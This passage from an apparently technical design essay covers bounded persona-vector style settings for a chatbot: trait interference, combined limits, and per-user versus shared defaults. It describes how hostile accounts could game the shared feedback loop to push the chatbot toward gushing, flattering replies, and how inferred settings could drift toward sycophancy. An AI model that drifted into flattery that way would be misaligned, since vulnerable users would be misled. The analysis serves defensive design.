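The formula treats the settings as independent, but real style traits overlap. If the developer uses persona vectors, warmth and agreeableness may point in similar directions inside the network. Take two vectors of length 1 whose cosine, a measure of how closely they align, is 0.8. Setting both to 0.3 shifts the activations by 0.57, compared with 0.42 if the vectors were at right angles. If all 20 vectors pointed the same way and each was set to 0.3, the shift would be 6.

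This matters because combining vectors can weaken the traits they produce. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at full strength. In 64 pairs, both traits still came through clearly. In 67, one trait stayed strong while the other weakened. In the remaining 40, both scores fell more than 20 points below what each trait had reached alone. All 40 combined two traits that the model did not show by default.

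Subbiah and colleagues found similar losses with writing styles. When they combined two vectors, the traits scored 16 to 40 points lower on average than they had alone, depending on the model and the method of combination. Several methods also made the text less coherent. With four vectors, most methods produced text with no trace of the requested styles. These were strong settings on small models. Bounds of ±0.3 might keep a chatbot well away from such failures, but checking this would require testing the settings together.

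The developer can test every pair of settings at their limits. Twenty settings make 190 pairs, and each pair has four extreme combinations, so this takes 760 tests. Testing every extreme combination of all 20 settings would take 2²⁰ tests, or more than a million, which is impractical. The developer could instead add a few hundred random combinations of all 20, and some chosen by people trying to produce the worst chatbot they can. High warmth, high agreeableness and low caution would be an obvious combination to try.

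The developer can also limit the combined distance, for example to 0.5. If the settings exceed that limit, the program shrinks them all by the same proportion. If all 20 moved equally, each could reach only 0.11.

This defence gives attackers a new way to interfere. Suppose honest users have moved four settings to 0.25, reaching the combined limit of 0.5. If an attacker pushes a fifth setting to 0.3, the program scales all five down to fit, which leaves the four honest settings at 0.21 and the attacker's at 0.26. The program can avoid this by refusing any change that would exceed the combined limit, but then an attacker who acts first can use up the limit and block honest users' later changes. The combined limit needs its own alarm under either approach.

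### Published relatives of this design

Each part of the design resembles something already published, but none of the papers above combines them. In SteerLM and the persona-vector studies, a person chooses the numbers, so there is no feedback loop to protect. Bose and colleagues' learning rules include a pull, and Kloft and Laskov's detector includes an alarm and a rollback, but neither team applied them to a chatbot's style.

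OpenAI's and Cursor's accounts of their own feedback loops describe tests before release, monitoring and quick corrections, but mention no daily limit on how far a trait may move and no fixed range it must stay in. Both companies adjust a model's weights, where such limits are hard to define. A commercial chatbot could still have bounded style settings without outsiders knowing. The arithmetic in this section follows from the rules, but it is not evidence of how well such a controller works with real users.

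### One setting for everyone, or one for each user

The developer could avoid most of this by letting each user choose a warmth setting that affects only that user's conversations. An attacker who picks 0.3 then makes the chatbot gush only in his own conversations. This setting needs no filter, vote counting or rate limit, and the user sees a change immediately.

Personal settings also suit honest users better when they disagree. If 60% of them want a warmth of 0.2 and 40% want −0.2, a shared setting based on the average would be 0.04, which none of them chose.

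Shared tuning still improves the chatbot for people who never open the settings menu, and it can reveal that the original anchor was a poor choice. A developer can get much of this benefit without letting votes control the setting directly, by studying the feedback every few months and having staff approve any new default.

Hard bounds are still necessary when users choose their own settings. Someone who is lonely or in crisis may choose the most flattering setting available, which does the same harm whether the user or a stranger chose it. Dong and colleagues raise a related worry about SteerLM, whose settings include toxicity and violence. They suggest letting users control only some of the attributes unless those users can show an acceptable reason for needing the rest. A game studio writing dialogue for a villain might qualify.

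This works only if users choose the warmth setting deliberately. If the chatbot infers each user's preferred warmth from the conversation, it can drift towards whatever that user rewards. The 2% of users who were easy to manipulate in the simulation by Williams and colleagues would be the most exposed. A visible control that changes only when the user changes it avoids this drift.

In a group chat or an open forum, several people see the same replies, so one person's setting would affect the others. The developer could use the default there, or let the group's owner choose.

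The default setting can also recreate the feedback loop if the developer sets the warmth for new users to the average level that existing users have chosen. If hostile accounts make up 4.1% of the accounts counted, and all pick the maximum of 0.3 while honest choices average 0, the default moves to 0.012. This shift is small, but it is larger if the developer counts only accounts that changed the setting. If one in ten honest users and every hostile account have done so, the hostile share rises from 4.1% to 30%, and the default moves to 0.09.
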